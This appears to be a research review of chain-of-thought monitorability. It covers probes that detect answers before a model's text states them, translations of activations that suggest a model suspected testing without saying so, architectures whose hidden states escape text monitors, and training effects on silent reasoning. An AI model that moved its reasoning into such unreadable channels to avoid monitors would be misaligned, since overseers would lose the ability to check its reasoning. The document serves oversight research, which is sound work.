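A model can reach its answer early in a chain of thought and then keep writing for pages. If researchers can read the final answer from the activations long before the text reveals it, the later text may add nothing to that answer. Reading activations also doesn't change the model's text, so it avoids the disturbance caused by editing it.

### Three curves to compare

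For multiple-choice questions, the procedure is:

1. Let the model reason and answer as usual. Record the answer it gives, right or wrong, because the next three steps try to predict that answer.
2. Train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the answer from the activations up to any given point in the reasoning.
3. Stop the reasoning at the same points and force an answer, as in the truncation tests.
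4. Show another model the text up to each point and ask which option the first model is heading for. Tell this reader not to solve the question itself, and let it reply "N/A" if the text doesn't lean towards an option yet.
5. On fresh questions, plot how often each method is right against the fraction of the reasoning completed.

If the probe and the forced answers are right from the start but the reader is right only later, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet show. If the three curves rise together, the text shows the answer about as soon as the model has it.

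In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but its text still reads like deliberation.

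The type of probe made a large difference. On MMLU, a probe that read one position at a time predicted R1's final answer 32% of the time, not much better than guessing. A probe that learned which earlier positions to draw on reached 88%, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A tester who tried only the simpler probe would have wrongly concluded that the activations didn't contain the answer.

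### Easy questions and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted both models' final choices well above chance from the first step, while the reader was much less accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods started with lower and more similar accuracy, then improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference in slope between the two accuracy curves. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 99% over the reasoning and the reader's rises from 20% to 96%. The slopes are 0.14 and 0.76, so the difference is 0.62. Two curves that stayed 30 points apart throughout would score zero, so the score should be reported with the curves.

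They also tested what happens if the model stops as soon as the probe is 95% confident and the probe's prediction becomes the answer. Goodfire's summary of *Reasoning Theater*, from the company where most of the team works, gives the savings in the last two columns:

| Model and questions | Slope difference, probe and reader | Slope difference, forced answer and reader | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
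|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS's slope differences on GPQA-Diamond are still about half of those on MMLU. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that the model mattered more than the difficulty. They forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. Across four sets of problems, a Gemma 4 model usually reached that sentence after 13–23% of its text, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

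The reader started predicting answers late on MMLU partly because it was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess and not to solve the question itself. A monitor allowed to solve easy questions could often have predicted the answer immediately. The gap therefore shows that the text didn't yet contain a stated preference, even though an overseer might have been able to anticipate the answer.

### What happens at changes of mind

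One MMLU question given to R1 asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that is correct for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

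To see which pattern was typical, Boppana and colleagues had a model mark every point where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These chains had one such point per 50 steps, versus one per 22 in the rest. The researchers conclude that these moments reflect real uncertainty. That seems right on average, but a single "wait" is weak evidence of uncertainty, because such moments were still almost half as frequent in the chains where the probe's confidence stayed high.

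Reconsiderations also did not consistently follow large shifts in the probe's prediction. For R1 on MMLU, they were about twice as common in the ten steps after such a shift as elsewhere. On GPQA-Diamond this pattern disappeared, and the results changed substantially with the size of the window and of the shift.

The early-stopping results give a more practical measure of what the later text contributes. On MMLU, R1 could skip two thirds of its text but lost about 3% of its correct answers, so the skipped text was mostly, though not entirely, dispensable. On GPQA-Diamond, it could skip only a third. (The 100.8% there amounts to about one extra correct answer.)

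### Sums that models work out as they write

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (earlier titled *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think*), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) asked whether models have the answer before they start writing. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and solved examples in the prompt show the model how to write out the steps. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every variable, layer and token position, then looked for the first position where a probe was more than 90% accurate.

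While Qwen2.5-7B was reading the question, the best probe got A right 18% of the time and B, which takes only one addition, 51% of the time. Accuracy on both passed 90% only during the written reasoning, and eight other models showed the same pattern. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't depend on, no probe ever read its value reliably. Activation patching gave results consistent with the probes, since swapping activations in the written steps changed the final answer, while swapping them in the question had little effect.

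The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The prompt dictated the steps, and by the end the model only had to add two numbers it had just written. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. But the study does show that the answer isn't always settled early.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found both patterns in the same models. They probed five small models on yes-or-no tasks, just before the first word of reasoning. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. When the task was to judge whether a social interaction is acceptable, the AUC was at least 0.99, and writing out the reasoning barely changed accuracy. On logical deduction, where reasoning usually helped most, the AUC was 0.69–0.88.

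### Controls for an early answer

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used a probe to read the carries in addition problems from a 7-billion-parameter model's activations. But in 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries, swapping the activations never produced the answer that the swapped carry implied. The probe alone therefore can't show that the model uses the carries. The model may still use them, because the swaps may have been made in the wrong place.

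The usual control is to push the activations along the direction the probe found and compare the result with an equally large push in an unrelated direction. When Cox and colleagues did this, pushing along the probe's direction flipped considerably more answers for most models and tasks. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to justify its new answer. However, because they pushed at every token of the reasoning, the experiment shows that the direction affects the answer while the model writes, but not that the model's state before the first word had already fixed the answer.

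Models also make early decisions when choosing actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe on models' internal activations and could sometimes predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would call a tool. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction flipped 7–79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often rationalised the new choice in its written reasoning.

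An early answer may also be a guess that the model checks in the later text. Suppose an answer forced a quarter of the way through the reasoning matches the final answer on 90 of 100 questions. If eight of the other ten answers change from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, the later text raises accuracy by 6 percentage points, even though it leaves 90 answers unchanged. Testers should report the changes in both directions as well as how often the early and final answers agree.

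Researchers can also corrupt the text that comes after the answer seems to settle. Scalena and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems, altering numbers after the sentence where the answer appeared to settle. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when a fifth of those numbers were wrong, but in only 72% when half were wrong. They describe the later text as having little to no effect, which fits the 95% figure better than the 72% figure.

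A powerful enough probe might compute the answer itself from information about the question in the activations. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels, and it performed no better than chance. That control is weak, because no probe could learn to predict real answers from random labels. A better control uses questions the model gets wrong. In Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a probe on Qwen3-8B predicted the model's own wrong answer on 80% of such questions and the correct answer on 12%, so it was mostly detecting the model's choice.

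Another useful control is a classifier given only text. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can decline to act, such a classifier predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.63. Probes of the model's activations did about as well (0.64–0.68) through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.98 at the end. Without the text-only figure, 0.68 could be mistaken for evidence that the model decided early. The 0.98 isn't evidence of an early decision either, because by then the activations may just reflect what the model has written.

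Probes can also pick up the option the model is about to mention instead of the one it will choose. Han and colleagues trained two probes on the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong option in a synthetic reasoning task. One predicted the option about to appear with 97% accuracy. The other predicted the final answer with 22% accuracy, when guessing would give 19%. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, though, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the text had mentioned any option. This problem therefore probably doesn't undermine the MMLU findings in *Reasoning Theater*, although Han and colleagues tested different models from the ones in that paper.

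### Which steps matter

Activations may also indicate which steps the answer depends on. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (ICML 2026), Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues took correct solutions to mathematics problems from five reasoning models. They removed steps as long as the model could still get the right answer from the rest in at least four of five tries. On average, 18–31% of the steps before the answer remained, depending on the model and problem set.

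They then trained probes to tell the important steps from the removable ones, using only the activations for the step itself, which can reflect earlier text but not later text. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging from the text, was right at most 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Part of the gap between the probes and Gemini comes from training, since the probes had labelled examples and Gemini had none. A smaller text model trained on the same labels did better than Gemini but still worse than the probes.

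Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations hold information that doesn't appear in the text. But their probe worked just as well on the activations of a second model that had only read the first model's solution, so the text must contain the information in some form. This is better evidence that readers overlook important steps than that the model leaves their importance out of the text.

### Translating activations into words

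A probe finds only what someone has trained it to find. If researchers could translate activations into ordinary language, they might see silent steps nobody had thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) trains two copies of a model to do this. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

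In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The translation of the model's activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation and changed related words to match. They then converted both versions back into activations and pushed the model along the difference. This worked about half the time, most often producing "mouse" or "house" as the new ending, so the translation had captured something the model used.

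Translations also suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested in cases where it never said so in writing. But the translations often contained false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, more than specifics.

In June 2026, *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested the method on three open-weight models, which had to answer about 900 competition math problems immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Greenblatt had assembled the problems. The paper translated the activation just before each answer. On one problem, about the slope of a line through two points, the translation for Gemma 3 27B included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2.

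Such clear cases were rare. Gemma solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The translations before those correct answers contained hints of relevant reasoning 76% of the time, but only 16% looked at all like a chain of thought. Only one of the translations before the 78 wrong answers looked like one. The post's answer to whether the translations reveal silent reasoning is "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

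Even the good translations may be invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fake translations after seeing only the problems, and the activation could be rebuilt from the best of ten fakes as well as from the real translation. The test also included an activation oracle, which Anthropic describes as a model trained to answer any question about activations in ordinary language. Given the activations for the problem text, the oracle produced fluent solutions that reached the right answer. It seemed to do so just as often when the model under study had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was probably solving the problems itself.

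Testing a translation by editing it requires a control. Gemma was asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The translation mentioned Carmichael numbers, composite numbers of a special kind, the smallest of which is 561. Removing that mistake from the translation and pushing the model along the difference between the original and edited versions produced the right answer. But across 65 problems, pushes based on each problem's own translation corrected 11 answers, and pushes taken from a random other problem corrected 10.

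## Limiting silent reasoning by the model's architecture

A model's architecture limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it has to write something down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this limit opaque serial depth, the length of the longest path through the model's computation that includes no step people can interpret. It is cruder evidence than probes and translations provide, but it doesn't require a trained model or miss silent reasoning that nobody thought to look for.

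### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network into small operations rather than layers, which would be simpler to count but aren't clearly defined in an unfamiliar design. Each operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to one number, counts as one step. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain of dependent operations counts. A sum of $n$ numbers takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

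Take an invented network that reads eight numbers, passes them through two hidden layers of eight units each, and puts out eight numbers:

- Each hidden layer multiplies its inputs by weights (1 step), adds up eight products (3 steps) and applies a function to the sum (1 step), for a total of 5.
- The output layer only multiplies and adds, which takes 4.
- The longest path is therefore 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 steps.

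Adding two hidden layers would raise the depth to 24. Doubling the width of every layer would quadruple the number of multiplications but raise the depth only to 17, because each of the three sums would take one extra step.

Now suppose the network runs 100 times in a row. If each run ends in a word that people can read, and the next run starts from the words so far, the longest silent path is still about 14 steps. If the eight output numbers instead go straight back in as the next inputs, the path is about 1,400 steps. Similarly, silent depth in a standard transformer grows with the number of layers, while in a design that feeds its hidden states back, it grows with the number of layers times the number of runs.

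Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, with a cap on size to exclude giant lookup tables. Finding that circuit is probably infeasible, so published figures are upper bounds, taken from circuits that compute the function but may not be the shallowest.

### Bounds for real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models by hand and also wrote a program that calculates them:

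| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text hardly affects the bound. For the 1B model, it is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8 steps. The program's figures are about 28% too high because it misses some shortcuts, but it takes seconds, while the hand calculation can take hours.

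They also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The model had 91 billion parameters, with 11 billion active for any one token. Its bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than dense ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts, because the model also had 28 layers against Gemma's 48, and the program evaluated it on 512 tokens of text against Gemma's maximum of about 128,000. The conclusion is still plausible, since a developer can add experts side by side without adding layers.

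Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ordering from the same program in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* It gave a depth bound of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a larger dense version. They trace the excess to a sorting step that groups tokens by expert for efficiency and is later undone, so it adds nothing to the real depth. A bound from the program therefore needs checking by hand before it is used to rank two designs.

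### Which text counts as interpretable

The figures above treat tokens as interpretable and everything else as opaque. For less familiar designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use the candidate text to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and asking what training optimised that text to do.

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replace this judgement with a fixed rule. An output counts as an interpretable point only if it meets these conditions:

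- The model first learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as prose, code or images.
- It can output only tokens whose meanings come from that early training, apart from a few special markers. This excludes hidden states, newly invented tokens and blends of several tokens.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it reads the tokens as some other kind of data. Without this condition, a developer could translate a model's activations into long passages of text and back at every step, and claim that the model reasons in words.

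They add that training must not send gradients, the signals used to adjust each weight, back through the tokens. Otherwise training could make the tokens carry whatever information helps the next layer, with no connection to their ordinary meaning.

The two teams disagree about some designs, such as one in which the model feeds back a blend of likely tokens instead of choosing a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend interpretable, because it consists of tokens and the training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues' rule counts it as opaque, so 1,000 such steps make the measured depth about 1,000 times greater.

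A developer can apply the rule before training, because it depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and how the company plans to run the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the model's weights but not its architecture or vocabulary, so the depth stays the same even if the model ends up writing gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the reasoning to stay legible but decided against it, because a developer would then learn a model's depth only after training it. The requirement would also encourage developers to train the model to write clean-looking text, which could make the text a less honest account of its reasoning.

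Their circuits use more powerful operations, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 73 steps for each of the 22 layers that attend to a short window, 79 for each of the 4 layers that attend to the whole text, and 32 for choosing the token, for a total of $22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1954$. The hand calculation with simpler operations gave 4,490 for the same model. A depth therefore means little unless the counting method is stated, and Sheffield and colleagues advise companies that keep their designs secret to report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

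For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and text length $S$, they give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens of text has a depth of $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5160$. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds only 240 to it.

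Among the open-weight models they examined, none that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

Two recent Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stand out. Kimi-K3 uses layers that carry a hidden state from token to token. Taken literally, this would make a silent chain as long as the text, but an equivalent calculation does much of the work in parallel, so the increase is moderate. Sheffield and colleagues still consider the increase somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a simple normalisation many times, which adds $2 \times 100 \times 61 = 12{,}200$ steps along the longest path. Each normalisation handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't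 do dangerous reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure to a flaw in their definition.

### DiffusionGemma and the judgement that decides its depth

Unlike the models discussed so far, Google's DiffusionGemma fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens and then revises the whole canvas in up to 48 steps. Each step passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that averages the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. When the canvas is finished, the model adds it to the text and starts another.

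Engels and colleagues calculated the depth with and without treating these intermediate states as interpretable:

| Model | Bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B (ordinary text) | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states interpretable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states opaque | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The larger figure assumes all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly ten times as deep as Gemma 4. The rest of the gap depends entirely on whether the blends count as readable.

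Engels and colleagues first tested how much information the blends need to carry. At every position, they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Scores on coding, mathematics and science problems stayed the same, so the model doesn't seem to rely on differences in probability among the unlikely tokens. But the test preserved the exact probabilities of the tokens it kept, which could also carry information.

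They then used 800 prompts from real conversations to check what the surviving tokens were. With the 3% cutoff, over 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same position or one nearby, even in the earliest steps. The intermediate states therefore look mostly like drafts of the final text, although the criterion for resemblance was loose and included any of a token's 50 nearest neighbours.

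DiffusionGemma also did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of whether a monitor can detect things such as the influence of a hint. These tests are weaker evidence about the blends because the responses ran over many canvases, and from one canvas to the next the model reasons through finished text like any other model. A problem within a single canvas could therefore occur without affecting the results much.

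In one of their own examples, the model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. In successful attempts, it often wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The answer depended on the 3, a readable token that doesn't appear in the finished text.

The figure of 1.1 is therefore reasonable only if the overseer records and reads the intermediate tokens. A monitor that sees only the finished canvas can't see a deleted 3 any more than it can see an activation. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that reading the intermediate states would make monitoring more expensive, and that their argument that these states are interpretable isn't conclusive. Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because their rule depends on how a state arises, not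 on what tests find in it.

### Loops, fed-back states and full bandwidth

A looped transformer, which Fortune reported is the design of GPT-6 Astra, multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of loops. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, so a model with few loops can stay close to the depth of conventional models, as OpenAI says Astra does. Any chain of reasoning longer than one pass still has to go through a written token. But in one proposed variant, the loops share a cache, so the early layers can reuse deep results from previous tokens, and the depth of silent reasoning grows with the length of the text.

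Coconut, a design from Meta, feeds the network's final hidden state back in as the next input for a set number of steps before it writes the answer. It doesn't write out any of these intermediate steps.

Full-bandwidth transformers keep the written tokens and add a hidden channel. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine each new token with the hidden state that produced it and feed both into the first layer. The total number of sequential steps grows no faster than in an ordinary transformer, which also runs one pass per token, but a long chain of these steps no longer has to go through the text.

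Applied to the 60-layer model above, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | What returns to the first layer without becoming text | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, any number of tokens | Nothing | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer, four loops per token | The state after each loop | about 20,600 |
| Coconut, 6 hidden steps | The final state of each step | about 31,000 |
| Coconut, 1,000 hidden steps | The final state of each step | about 5.2 million |
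| Full-bandwidth transformer, 1,000 tokens | The final state at each token | about 5.2 million |

The full-bandwidth design is probably the most troublesome for an overseer, because its output looks like an ordinary chain of thought. It also has commercial appeal. Wang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models matched or approached ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, with almost no extra computation per token. Before fine-tuning, the full-bandwidth models often reached their answers with less written reasoning. This effect was weaker after fine-tuning on worked solutions, perhaps because ordinary models had written those solutions out in full.

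Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that these models used very little of the available depth. The text of a conversation doesn't contain the hidden states, so recovering them exactly takes one pass per token, in order. The researchers tried an approximation that processes all the tokens at once and repeats the pass a few times, with each repeat carrying hidden information one token further. On four solutions averaging 420 tokens, three passes reproduced the cached activations to within about 1.2% and gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. Further passes barely helped. If the models had depended on silent chains hundreds of passes long, three passes shouldn't have been enough. However, training never used more than three passes, and a large model rewarded for solving hard problems might learn to use many more.

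### Do the hidden steps do real work?

Researchers have tested this by removing or altering the hidden steps in Coconut and in CODI, a related design. CODI is trained to give the right answer while matching the internal states of a model that reasons in writing.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained small models on two tasks, following links through a graph and school arithmetic. They included a control that had the same number of extra positions but fed no hidden state back. Then they removed the hidden steps and measured accuracy:

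| Model | Graph task, with → without hidden steps | Arithmetic, with → without hidden steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

On arithmetic, Coconut depends on its hidden steps. It also beats the control by 9 points, which suggests that feeding the state back helps beyond the effect of the extra computation. On the graph task, the model barely needs the hidden steps, although it scores 98% with them. The model in the last row did better at arithmetic without its hidden steps, so they can also hurt performance.

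Earlier researchers decoded candidate routes through the graph from Coconut's hidden steps and concluded that the steps explore several routes at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the control, which has no feedback. As with probes, decoding something from a hidden step doesn't establish that the model reasons with it.

Even where the hidden steps matter, each one may not build on the one before. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of six hidden steps to zero and let the model continue. This changed roughly 10–20% of arithmetic answers in several models, but mostly under 10% of answers to common-sense questions. The effect of this change often skipped the next steps and went straight to a later one. In models that reasoned in writing, the influence mostly passed from each step to the next.

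Liang and Pan (2026) found a similar result in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* on problems that require repeating a calculation many times. CODI mainly stored the last one or two intermediate values. Raising the number of hidden steps from 1 to as many as 20 didn't reliably produce a longer calculation, even though the measured depth would have risen roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

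Hidden steps can still carry a good deal of content. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) moved the whole hidden sequence from one problem into another, and the answer shifted towards that of the first problem. Removing the early steps sharply reduced performance. Together, these studies support treating the hidden steps as real computation whose importance varies by task. However, the models were small and most had only about six hidden steps, so the studies don't show what a large model could learn to do with thousands.

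### What depth leaves out

Depth sets only the maximum length of a silent chain of reasoning, so a low figure is more informative than a high one. A low figure limits the length of silent chains however the model is trained, while a high figure shows only that the architecture allows long ones. Even a low figure allows a lot of silent reasoning. The leading models can already do work in a single pass that would take a human several minutes, and a chain of several thousand elementary operations is not obviously too short for a simple deception.

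Depth also barely reflects parallel work, as the widened toy network showed, which may be why it tracks ability so loosely. Gould, Ward and colleagues found in *Think Fast* that the no-CoT time horizon doubled about once a year, while depth in open-weight models has been growing at a rate that would double it in three to four years. The two trends cover different models, but the gap suggests that most of the recent gain in silent ability came from something other than longer serial chains.

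For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues propose a second number, the total computation in any group of models that exchange information without readable text. If many agents that each reason at length in hidden states start sending one another those states instead of English messages, the depth may hardly change, but the amount of reasoning nobody can read grows enormously.

A model's depth stays the same if its chain of thought drifts into private shorthand that nobody can follow, because each token still counts as an interpretable point. Depth also stays the same when a developer trains a model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out over several steps, although less of its reasoning then appears in the text.

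## How training moves reasoning into or out of the text

A model's design fixes its opaque serial depth, but training determines how much silent work the model learns to do within that limit, and also shapes what it writes. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, seems to move reasoning out of the text. Reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's attempts at problems that score well, can move reasoning into or out of the text, depending on what the score rewards.

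### Pretraining and perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came $i$-th, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

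OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (10 November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text affect two proxies for monitorability. These are what a model can do without a chain of thought (CoT) and CoT controllability, which is how far the model can change its written reasoning when told to. Lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) was associated with stronger reasoning without text, and some architectural changes also strengthened it. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

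The link with perplexity plausibly arises because pretraining rewards silent reasoning whenever the text skips a step, which human writing constantly does. A base model gets one forward pass for each token it predicts. If its training text reads "the three invoices, for 140, 85 and 230 dollars, came to a total of", the model has to do the addition silently to give 455 a high probability. But perplexity also falls when a model learns more facts or gets better at imitating style, so a given improvement in perplexity may bring little silent reasoning.

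*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects results showing a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought (CoT). Changes of architecture, such as the recurrent depth that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, can add to the effect. Draganover asks every leading developer to publish its base models' perplexities alongside their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

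A correlation across models can't show that lower perplexity causes silent reasoning ability, because newer models also tend to differ in size, data and later training. Comparing OpenAI's models over time is a partial check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If perplexity drives silent ability, most of the progress in those three years should have come from written reasoning, which is roughly what Ward and colleagues found for the period after GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5 would be a better test, because their base models have about the same perplexity. A large gap between them in no-CoT tests would have to come from something else.

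Comparisons between developers are much less reliable. Models split text into tokens differently, which changes the score even when the predictions are equally good. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 500 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other splits it into 200, the figures are 2.5 and 12.2. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference, but not differences from testing on different text. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had little held-out text to test on, so even OpenAI's own curve may be somewhat distorted.

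### From silent ability to what a monitor can see

A model that can do more silently may still write out what an overseer needs. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, therefore measure monitorability directly, with 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention: the researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the model. They always tell the monitor that the hint was there, even when it wasn't, so that the only difference lies in what the model wrote.
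- Process: the problem has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. If the model gets the right answer, it presumably used one of them, and the monitor has to find signs of it.
- Outcome property: the result itself reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have tampered with something.

The score, called g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should catch and clears 95% of the cases it should clear scores 0.76, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues chose it because training changes how often a model misbehaves, and common measures change with that rate. For example, a monitor that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.99 if the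 model misbehaves half the time but 0.66 if it misbehaves 1% of the time. Its g-mean² is 0.98 either way.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a family of models whose pretraining compute varies a hundredfold. OpenAI gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared them at equal accuracy. A smaller model that wrote more was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that wrote less. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computation and slightly reduces ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

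This is better evidence than a correlation between released models, because all the models here had the same later training. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was far from the trend. Accuracy was also matched only on subjects like those in training, so the small model may lose more ability on other subjects than this comparison shows.

### Reinforcement learning

There is good reason to expect reinforcement learning to keep reasoning in the text, because when the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces whatever writing helps the model reach it. But the same process could also make the reasoning harder to monitor, since models may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards, or the text may drift.

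In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitorability rose in the first steps of two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and then hardly changed. Two runs from one company can't rule out a decline at larger scales, as OpenAI acknowledged. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined the early rise across several model families and training subjects and found that it wasn't universal and depended strongly on the training data, especially its diversity.

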